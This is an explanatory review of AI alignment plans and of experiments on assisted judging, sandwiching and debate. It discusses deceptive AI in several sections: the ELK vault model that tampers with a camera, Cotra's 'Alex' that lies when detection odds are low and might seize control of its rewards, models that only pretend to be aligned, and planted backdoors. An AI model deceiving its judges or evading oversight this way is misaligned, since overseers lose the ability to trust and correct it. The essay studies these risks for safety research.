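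In April 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) described a new option in OpenAI's Codex that goes beyond advising people. When users choose it, a separate agent approves or blocks, in their place, actions that would take a coding agent outside its restricted environment.

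## The alignment strategies of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2022

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's alignment plan in *Our approach to alignment research*. The tools that summarized books, quoted web pages and wrote critiques were early steps in that larger plan. DeepMind's alignment team and Anthropic described their own strategies in March 2023. None of the three assumed that human feedback alone would be enough to align AI more capable than people. OpenAI counted more than the others on AI systems to make up for the limits of human feedback.

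### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its alignment plan had three parts: train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and train models to do alignment research.

OpenAI's evidence for the human feedback part of its strategy was InstructGPT, which took about 20,000 hours of feedback to train. By selling access to it, OpenAI also learned things that it hadn't learned from public benchmarks, such as that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original GPT-3. But OpenAI expected AGI to be far harder to align, because InstructGPT wasn't smarter than people, and they could easily supervise most of what customers asked it to do.

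OpenAI said the main weakness of RLHF was that "it assumes that humans can accurately evaluate the tasks our AI systems are doing." On harder work, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, it feared that people would judge poorly and that models might become sycophantic. Its main answer was recursive reward modeling, with the three tools as first attempts. It was also preparing a set of programming tasks that people can't judge reliably without help. The assistance would also have to work on very creative answers, like the AlphaGo program's surprising 37th move against a Go champion, because judges need to tell whether a strange answer is brilliant or meant to mislead them.

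OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. So it chose a smaller goal, to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. The system would help make its successors safer, and human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work, which OpenAI believed was substantially easier than doing the research.

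The plan left out the question of whom AI should be aligned to, which OpenAI called important but did not discuss. That is a large omission, given how much InstructGPT reflected its particular labelers and customers. OpenAI also listed five limitations:

- It was doing too little research on robustness (whether good behavior survives unusual or hostile inputs) and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).
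- AI assistants could amplify their own small biases and weaknesses when they help with evaluation.
- AGI might pose very different problems from today's models, and after a sudden jump in ability the lessons of InstructGPT might be of little use.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal.
- The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be dangerous unless someone had aligned it properly.

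The last of these would do the plan the most damage. If it is true, people have to align the helper without its help.

### Leike's defense

Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, defended the plan that December in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. His argument relies mainly on three premises:

1. Language models already know a great deal about what people value, and a modest amount of training gets them to act on it.
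2. Evaluating work is easier than producing it, and this is true of alignment research.
3. People only need to align a system that is good enough to help with alignment research, not one that is far smarter than they are.

If all three hold, people can supervise an automated alignment researcher by judging its work, and it can then help with the harder problems.

Leike based his claim that modest training is enough on InstructGPT. Labelers preferred it to a model 100 times larger, and he wrote that he would have been amazed if they had preferred it to one even five times larger. Its training used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 practice answers, few enough that people could have labeled every one by hand. He added that this was alignment "on easy mode," since the models weren't yet smarter than their judges.

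A system built for the smaller goal could also be worse than people at biology or politics. It wouldn't need an internet connection, a lasting memory or goals of its own, and it could be slow and expensive because it wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. It wouldn't have to report every flaw it noticed, as long as people had another way to find them. But Leike wanted more caution than usual in one respect, because the system's research would shape the next generation of AI, which would give a badly aligned system a route to power.

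### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Leike's clearest example comes from computer science. A puzzle with 50 on-off switches has about 10¹⁵ possible settings. Finding one that meets a list of conditions may take a very long search, but checking a proposed setting takes moments. Most computer scientists believe that many problems in the large class called NP are like this. But nobody knows a quick way to check, in general, a claim that *no* setting works, and "this program has no flaws" is closer to that kind of claim.

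His everyday examples included smartphones, which are easier to compare than to build, and employees, whose managers spend much less time assessing the work than the employees spend doing it. He also gave nutritional supplements as a case where buyers can't evaluate the product. Because checking supplements takes expensive laboratory equipment, many contain harmful substances or too little of the active ingredient.

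Chess shows that people's ability to judge depends on what they get to see. Leike pointed out that spectators can usually tell who is ahead in a game they couldn't play well themselves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses chess as a warning instead, because a novice has great difficulty spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. Both are right, since anyone can see who won a finished game, but judging a single move means predicting how the game will go. People who evaluate an AI's work are in the novice's position whenever acting on the answer to see what happens would be too risky or expensive.

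For academic research, Leike cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12. The committees nevertheless agreed 77% of the time about whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time about accepting the top-rated ones.

Chance alone could account for much of the 77% agreement. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is about the usual rate, two committees choosing at random would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The real committees exceeded that by 14.5 points, or 39% of the maximum possible gain over chance. The equivalent figure for InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed 73% of the time when chance was 50%, is 46%. At the same acceptance rate, 23% disagreement also means that each committee rejected nearly half of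 the papers the other accepted, or 11.5% of all submissions. The reviews do carry information, as Leike argued, but not enough to settle whether a particular paper is sound. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, and Leike limited his claim to the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

He also listed exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing the dog in the encrypted data. Such exceptions are rare in ordinary work, but adversaries look for them. One of Leike's examples is a backdoor, a hidden way of making a model misbehave, which an attacker can plant by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick could read all the training code and approve it.

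Reviewers also lose their best way of checking a program if they can't risk running it. Leike conceded that rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than finding a flaw someone had hidden in it. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether any given program behaves in a specified way.

Leike admitted that his examples don't prove that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But he argued that if it weren't, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a good argument about honest colleagues, but it is weaker for a system that might be hiding something and that produces papers faster than people can repeat the experiments.

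Leike also acknowledged that alignment researchers largely disagree about which theoretical work counts as progress. He proposed concentrating on things people can measure, such as how accurately assisted judges tell a good answer from one deliberately made worse. The principle is therefore fairly reliable for experiments that others can repeat, but not for arguments about the behavior of much more capable systems, which nobody can test yet. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he still counted automated alignment research among the "hard fuzzy tasks," on which he reported little progress.

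### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's alignment team expected AGI to come from larger versions of existing models, trained with RLHF. It thought the main danger was a system that seeks power, either because training had rewarded the wrong behavior or because the system had learned a goal that matched the designers' wishes in training but not in new situations. The team expected such a system to emerge mostly during RLHF, OpenAI's main alignment technique, because RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed. People might then miss the problem, because the system would hide its goal and its internal workings are hard to read.

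Some of the DeepMind team's projects, including Sparrow, debate, and feedback on a model's reasoning as well as its results, aimed to make models behave better. Others aimed to detect dangerous models by studying their internal workings, cross-examining them for inconsistencies and testing what they could do. The team considered its methods for building aligned models similar to OpenAI's, but it was less confident that these methods would work by default and relied more on detection. It mostly expected other people to build AI research assistants. DeepMind had not officially endorsed the team's views.

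The team had also discussed MIRI's arguments for expecting a catastrophe, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects eight members' personal views on them. In its strategy, the team agreed with MIRI that a good training signal doesn't guarantee that a system ends up with the intended goals. It disagreed with MIRI's claim that people can't cooperate to slow AI development, and thought interpretability was possible, though probably very hard.

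Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how difficult alignment would be, so it prepared for a range of possibilities. RLHF and Constitutional AI might already be largely sufficient, alignment might take a major scientific effort, or it might be impossible. If it was impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and persuade the world not to build very advanced AI. Anthropic warned that an impossible problem could look like an easy one until very powerful systems existed.

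Anthropic's work on supervision, if it succeeded, would produce models that passed even very hard tests, but a model that was only pretending to be aligned would pass them too. Anthropic therefore gave interpretability a large role, hoping to tell the two apart by reverse-engineering the networks, an approach it called a "big, risky bet."

It still thought that supervision with AI help might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities. It was nearly as enthusiastic about process-oriented learning, which rewards a system for using methods that people understand and approve, rather than for the outcome. For example, a system that manages investments would be rewarded for having sound reasons for each trade, not for profit, so it would gain nothing from a profitable scheme that people couldn't understand. This is harder for the judges, who have to understand the method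 instead of just checking the balance.

| | OpenAI | DeepMind's alignment team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted judging | The main direction | One of several big bets | Possibly the best way past human ability |
| Interpretability | Admittedly too little | A big bet, mainly for detection | A "big, risky bet" that could expose models playing along |
| Robustness | Admittedly too little | People search for inputs that cause bad behavior | Models search for such inputs automatically |
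| Account of the danger | Find out by experiment where methods fail | A specific path to power-seeking | A range from easy to impossible |
| AI that does alignment research | The central goal | A small part of the plan | A benefit of more honest models |

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used AI to help people judge model outputs, but DeepMind and Anthropic put more weight than OpenAI did on evidence that doesn't depend on what a model shows its judges. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) uses a thought experiment to show why they might need such evidence. If a model guarding a diamond tampers with the security camera, its judges could still see the diamond on screen after it has been stolen.

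### A model that knows about the theft

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that runs a vault protecting a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks perfect. But the prediction model must have represented the tampering somehow to predict that footage. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in cases like this.

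Engineers could train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two question-answerers. A "direct translator" puts what the prediction model has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers on the simple scenes, so the engineers can't tell from the labels which one they have trained. If a sophisticated plan fools the camera, the translator will report the theft, but the simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

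The translator and the simulator match the labels equally well when every label is correct, but training favors the simulator when some labels are wrong. If misleading footage causes people to mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes, the translator matches 9,950 labels and the simulator matches all 10,000.

Christiano and colleagues thought that extra cameras and more attentive judges would help, but they didn't want to depend on adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, described a proposal in its *ELK prize results* that uses pairs of scenes with the same footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A simulator has to give the same answer for both, so engineers could reward answers that differ, but a model could also earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the scenes.

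Leike considered cases where the model can't explain what it knows, such as a system that designs effective drugs but can't say why they are safe. He proposed discarding whatever the model can't support. If its program depends on a number being prime and it offers no evidence, an assistant can point this out and people can reject the program, whether the model was right or lying. He took the prime number example from work on obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even an honest debater may be unable to find. This approach would discard some good work, but he thought alignment research could tolerate the loss.

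He also doubted that the problem was common. The gap between the flaws OpenAI's critic could detect and those it could describe was surprisingly small, and the team had since struggled to produce a clear example of the problem. But he worried that the gap wasn't shrinking as models grew.

Discarding unsupported work protects people only if they notice that support is missing. In the vault example nothing seems to be missing, because people treat the footage as the evidence. A stricter rule, rejecting every plan that people can't follow, would rule out much of what made the system useful. Christiano and colleagues feared that if the most effective systems choose plans people can't understand, somebody will build them anyway. Leike's reply is therefore more convincing for an alignment researcher working inside one laboratory than for products in a competitive market.

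### When judges' mistakes reward deception

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) argued that human feedback would push a capable model away from honesty. She imagined a company that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many difficult tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. By then Alex would understand how people train it and what they tend to get wrong. Whenever the judges hold a false belief, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by not saying that the Earth goes around the Sun. Cotra called the resulting strategy "playing the training game," which means looking as safe and helpful as possible while doing whatever earns the most reward.

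Magma could hire more thoughtful judges, set traps for Alex and punish the lies it finds. Cotra expected this to fix most everyday safety problems but not to remove the incentive to deceive. If an honest answer earns 1 point, an undetected lie earns 1.5 and a detected lie loses 10, then a lie with detection probability p earns 1.5 − 11.5p on average. That is more than honesty earns whenever p is below about 4.3%. Better judges and harsher penalties reduce the number of lies that outscore honesty, but those that remain are the ones judges are least able to catch. Even if none remained, honesty and the training game would earn the same reward, so training would still not favor honesty.

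While Alex stays in the laboratory, this might lead only to flattery and white lies, which human employees also use. Cotra worried about the later stage, when many copies of Alex do research faster than anyone can follow. Alex's best strategy could then be to seize control of its rewards, and punishing a failed attempt might only teach it to be more patient.

Her conclusion, that a takeover would be more likely than not, depends on three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this style of training keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She made these assumptions to show what better precautions would have to achieve, and didn't claim that companies would race ahead or be so careless. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, agreed that the risk was serious but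 rejected the view that people are doomed if very powerful AI arrives soon.

Cotra also excluded advanced forms of debate and recursive reward modeling, so her argument doesn't refute OpenAI's plan. But it does set a high standard for the plan, because assisted judges would have to leave Alex almost no lies that would increase its reward. Leike's general answer to such worries was to keep supervising systems after deployment, so that there is always some chance they will be checked. But random checks only help against lies that a judge would recognize.

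The least certain step in Cotra's argument is that occasional rewards for deception would lead a model to deceive as a general strategy. Some people told her that models might learn honesty instead, even for a slightly lower reward, because it might be simpler to learn, but she thought it dangerous to count on that. Christiano, who had worked on both RLHF and the vault problem, was less sure that things would go badly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that the arguments could justify a 50% probability that models would hide bad goals despite simple countermeasures, but not 90%.

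### Using unaligned AI to align AI

In December 2022, Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* relayed a message from Yudkowsky and Soares. The two praised OpenAI for publishing a plan, because writing one down puts an organization's crucial assumptions in one place where people can check them. But they disagreed with the plan itself, which they described as "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI." Yudkowsky had the impression that DeepMind and Anthropic had no plan at all, though Bensinger noted that nobody had asked either company. When a reader asked about MIRI's own plan, a staff member replied that MIRI didn't have one, because no research direction it knew of seemed hopeful enough.

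Earlier that year, Soares had given one reason for pessimism in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He predicted a "sharp left turn," in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its good behavior doesn't keep up. Experience with weaker systems would then be a poor guide. OpenAI listed a sudden jump among its plan's limitations but expected the transition to be fairly gradual.

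Yudkowsky and Soares held back their full critique and asked readers to write their own first. The researcher John Wentworth objected to the method of building something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, because it fails if the first serious problem is hidden or fatal. He called plans to use AI for alignment "Godzilla strategies."

Another reader argued that tests can't distinguish an aligned system from an intelligent one that is pretending, since both behave well while people are choosing which system to release. In terms of probability, passing a test multiplies the odds that a system is aligned by

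P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | unaligned).

If a pretender always passes, this ratio is 1, and passing any number of tests provides no evidence. But if a pretender passed each of 50 independent tests with probability 0.9, passing them all would multiply the odds that a system isn't pretending by about 190. Real tests aren't independent, because a model that passes one is likely to pass similar ones, so the true figure would be lower. The argument is therefore much weaker for the systems OpenAI hoped to use first, which would be worse at pretending.

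MIRI's researchers doubted that such systems could help. They thought good alignment research requires the ability to plan creatively toward a goal, and that this same ability makes an AI dangerous. Leike offered the counterexample of a system that only proves theorems, whose proofs a simple program can check. Such a system would be useful and fairly safe, but somebody would still have to decide which theorems matter for safety, because a proof checker can't.

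A third reader paraphrased the plan as building an AI to make people smarter and then trying again, and wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure for changing course. The request was reasonable, and Leike didn't fully meet it in his defense of the plan. He placed the burden of proof on anyone who says a new system is sufficiently aligned, but named no result that would make OpenAI slow down.

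### Speeding up AI in general

A system that can do alignment research can probably help with other AI research too. Leike acknowledged that most of the daily work is the same: writing code, training models and looking at graphs. If alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI is eight years away, a tool that doubles the speed of both kinds of research cuts those times to five and four years, so alignment is still finished a year too late. If the tool doubles the speed of alignment research but makes other AI research only 1.5 times as fast, alignment is finished in five years and dangerous AI arrives in 5.3.

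Leike replied that companies would automate AI research anyway. Once they had, OpenAI could put more computing power into alignment whenever its techniques fell short, which he thought easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. Researchers could also direct the system to questions that mainly help alignment. He also argued that computing power drives AI progress more than research does. In the past trends he cited, computing power doubled every 3.4 months and efficiency every 16 months, or about 11.5 times and 1.7 times growth a year. Leike didn't put much weight on this argument, since the trend might not last and someone might discover a much better design.

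The claim that automation will happen anyway is plausible, but it shows only that OpenAI's contribution to the speedup might be small. The rest of the reply depends on whether a company would move computing power from products to safety when it mattered, and the plan did not commit OpenAI to doing so.

Critics had already made a similar complaint about RLHF, that it sped up the whole field by making AI more profitable. Anthropic answered that its later safety methods, including Constitutional AI, would have been impossible without RLHF. Christiano, who gave the fullest defense, wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Debate and recursive reward modeling needed the same techniques. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language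 models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

One critic thought this was far too low. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and judged that the effect on the industry was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was conversational and easy to try, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked about as well, and that Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built RLHF or something equally good without him.

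The InstructGPT results count somewhat against Christiano's claim about imitation, since labelers usually preferred the full RLHF model to the imitation-trained one. The results don't show how many customers would have cared about the difference. His argument that others would soon have developed RLHF is stronger, though it also reduces the credit he can claim for its benefits. He didn't think every improvement to RLHF counts as safety research. The work he most wanted to see included training models to give correct answers when people can't easily judge the results and nothing else can check them.

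## Experiments on whether assisted judges and debates find the truth

When people can't tell whether a model's answer is right, they also can't tell whether an assistant has helped them judge it. OpenAI's plan relied on assisted judges for such answers, so researchers needed a way to score them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested testing the judges on questions that some people can answer and others can't.

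### Sandwiching

Cotra called the design "sandwiching" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts supervise the model by any method they like, but without the experts' help. The experts score the result only at the end. In one of her examples, people who can't program try to get a coding model to solve puzzles as well as one trained by software engineers. In another, people who speak only one of two languages supervise a translation model with at most a dictionary to help them.

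The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model smarter than people, except that they can find out afterward where they went wrong. Cotra hoped that a method that worked in several fields, and for people at several skill levels, would keep working once models surpassed the best experts, but no sandwiching experiment can test whether it would.

One reader of Cotra's post compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, where the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The reader argued that people have had this problem for centuries, and that an owner who also knows the law still usually gets a much better contract. Cotra was very unsure how much the work would help against a model that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave. She expected smaller deceptions to appear first, which would at least give researchers something to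 study.

### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test. Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant and another 100 without it. One group had exam questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from high school to professional level. The other had questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, although reading a story properly takes 15 to 30 minutes.

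| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people using the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them.

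Bowman and colleagues ran a small experiment, with five people hired for each of two tasks. They dropped one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% alone, well above the model. Sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model at the task, but dropping these two also made it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible for people supervising a superhuman model, though their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work.

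A more serious problem is that the assistant made people overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% but was right only 81% of the time.

This assistant was unreliable, but nobody had trained it to mislead, which made the test easier. Suppose an assistant gets a true-or-false question wrong 30% of the time, independently in each conversation. It will give the wrong answer in all of three separate conversations only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so asking again exposes most errors. A deceptive model would give the same wrong answer every time, with consistent supporting details, and could also choose to mislead only on questions people can't check. Even unintentional errors aren't fully independent, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it. Participants did sometimes accept confident false claims.

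A recent sandwiching experiment addresses a different weakness of supervisors, who may not be able to say what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a model plans a website by asking the user small, mostly multiple-choice questions, then writes a requirements document. The score is the share of the user's actual requirements that the document meets. The method scored higher than ordinary conversation, 0.67 against 0.50 with GPT-5 and 0.55 against 0.36 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini scored 0.46 when it asked nothing, so much of its gain came from removing a conversation that had lowered its score. In the main experiments, another language model played the user. These experiments show that easy questions can draw out what a user wants, but they don't show that the user could find mistakes in the website.

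### Debate depends on the judge

Judging a debate is harder than judging a chat with a helpful assistant, because one of the two debaters usually has to argue for a wrong answer. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), argued that debate's success depends on facts about people that machine learning research can't supply. They expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, so that someone who drops a bias when it is pointed out would become more accurate than she would be alone, while someone with strong confirmation bias would reward debaters for feeding it.

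This suggests a threshold, because training favors whatever wins more often. If the truth wins 55% of debates on some question and the best lie wins 45%, a debater trained to win should learn to tell the truth every time, and to lie every time if the percentages are reversed. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and didn't know which side of it people were on. It might also differ so much between questions that even good judges fall below it on many.

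Models in 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters. The experimenters must know the right answer to a question that the judge can't already answer. The judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters say, so the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw would not make a useful debate. In one informal trial, two computer scientists debated a technical question before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest debater as a result. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions.

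### Short debates about stories

The first careful studies found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to a QuALITY question in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. Judges who saw the quotations without the arguments did best.

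That result might have occurred because the arguments for the two sides didn't respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals by other writers and gave judges up to five minutes. With the arguments and rebuttals, judges chose the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 75% when they had only the story and quotations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it nearly vanished when the rules gave judges a stronger reason to skip questions they were unsure about. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

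### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Two years later, debate had a large effect on questions from the same collection. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the story to two language models and hid it completely from the judge. The models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in at most 900 words, and software marked each quotation that appeared in the story. For comparison, they also tested "consultancy," in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

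| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The debate result is encouraging because the selection used no information about which answers were true. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

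The jump from 60% to 88% overstates how much the arguments helped, because judges of a debate also saw quotations, while the other judges saw only the question. Quotations alone had already helped readers in 2022. Parrish and colleagues isolated the effect of the arguments by giving both groups the same evidence. For Khan and colleagues, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is a fairer measure, since consultants could quote too. Even that lead partly reflects how hard it is to work with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time and faces no opponent.

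### Missing information and missing skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges that lacked information, such as the text of a story, and judges that lacked skill, such as the ability to follow a proof. The second case is closer to the position of people supervising a superhuman model. The experiments used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with language models as judges and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters.

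On reading tasks where judges couldn't see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest model, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the other text questions, judges could see everything the debaters could, and the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse than when it answered directly. Debate still beat consultancy throughout.

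| Experiment | What judges had without a debate | Effect of adding the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | No improvement |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for five minutes, quotations | No improvement |
| Khan and colleagues | The question only | Large gain |
| Kenton and colleagues, reading | The question only | Gain, except for the weakest judge |
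| Kenton and colleagues, other text questions | Everything the debaters had | Small or no gain |

The pattern suggests that much of debate's early success came from giving judges evidence they lacked. The studies also differed in other ways. Kenton and colleagues used only AI models as judges and suspected that these were at a disadvantage because training had made them better at answering questions than at weighing arguments. The debaters' skill also matters. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which skilled human debaters helped judges who couldn't see the story, but GPT-4 debaters did not.

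### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater is supposed to win by pointing to the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the "obfuscated arguments problem," in which the honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't find the flaw.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. One of those assertions is false. The honest debater may know that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without revealing any factors. But identifying the false assertion requires narrowing down where the factor is, which is far harder. If the honest debater guesses, it will challenge a true assertion 999 times out of 1,000. The dishonest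 debater can make this argument with little effort, because it doesn't need to know which assertion is false either.

Changing the judge's rule doesn't solve the problem. If the judge accepts an argument until someone names the faulty step, a flawed argument wins when no one can find that step. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims there is a faulty step somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, including a sound one.

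Leike replied that judges should reject whatever the model can't support. For primes, this rule would rarely make judges reject a true claim, since every prime has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is more likely to do so when a true claim has no short proof. A careful reviewer may be right that a large program has no security holes, but the only support may be a long list of parts in which the reviewer found none, which looks much like the dishonest debater's 1,000 ranges.

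In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address the problem. One debater divides a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the single false one. The proposal is theoretical. The reading experiments provide little evidence about the problem, because a false claim about a short story usually conflicts with some sentence that the honest debater can quote.

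### Debate as a source of rewards

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge answer a question, but the original proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts, so that honesty would become the winning strategy. The kind of mistake a judge makes matters in training as well as the number, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

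Kenton and colleagues looked at this by letting the consultant, or one of the debaters, argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. When a consultant chose wrongly, judges usually went along with it. In a debate they caught many more of the wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Imagine a model that is right on 84 of 100 questions. After a consultancy, the judge approves 80 of the right answers and 13 of the 16 wrong ones. After a debate, she approves 75 and 8. Both judges give 83 correct verdicts, but debate cuts the number of rewarded errors from 13 to 8. (The 84% is the model's actual accuracy on the text questions without a hidden article, and the judges' figures are invented.)

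*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters. Its results separate the value of hearing both sides from the value of having them respond to each other. In its "double consultancy" setup, the judge hears a consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
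|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions, and a bit more than half on the harder ones. Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after two. The training taught models to defend whichever answer they were given, so the results don't show that debate makes a model's own answers more honest.

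Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges' verdicts as reward labels in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic responds, either agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic can't help just by supplying hidden evidence.

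The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. For each kind of solution, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right and R is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41.

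| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. So debate can help a judge who isn't missing any information, though Kenton and colleagues had found little sign of this.

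Elasky and colleagues traced the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one. OpenAI's trainers made a similar mistake when they marked answers wrong because of bugs that CriticGPT had invented. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed together in two of them.

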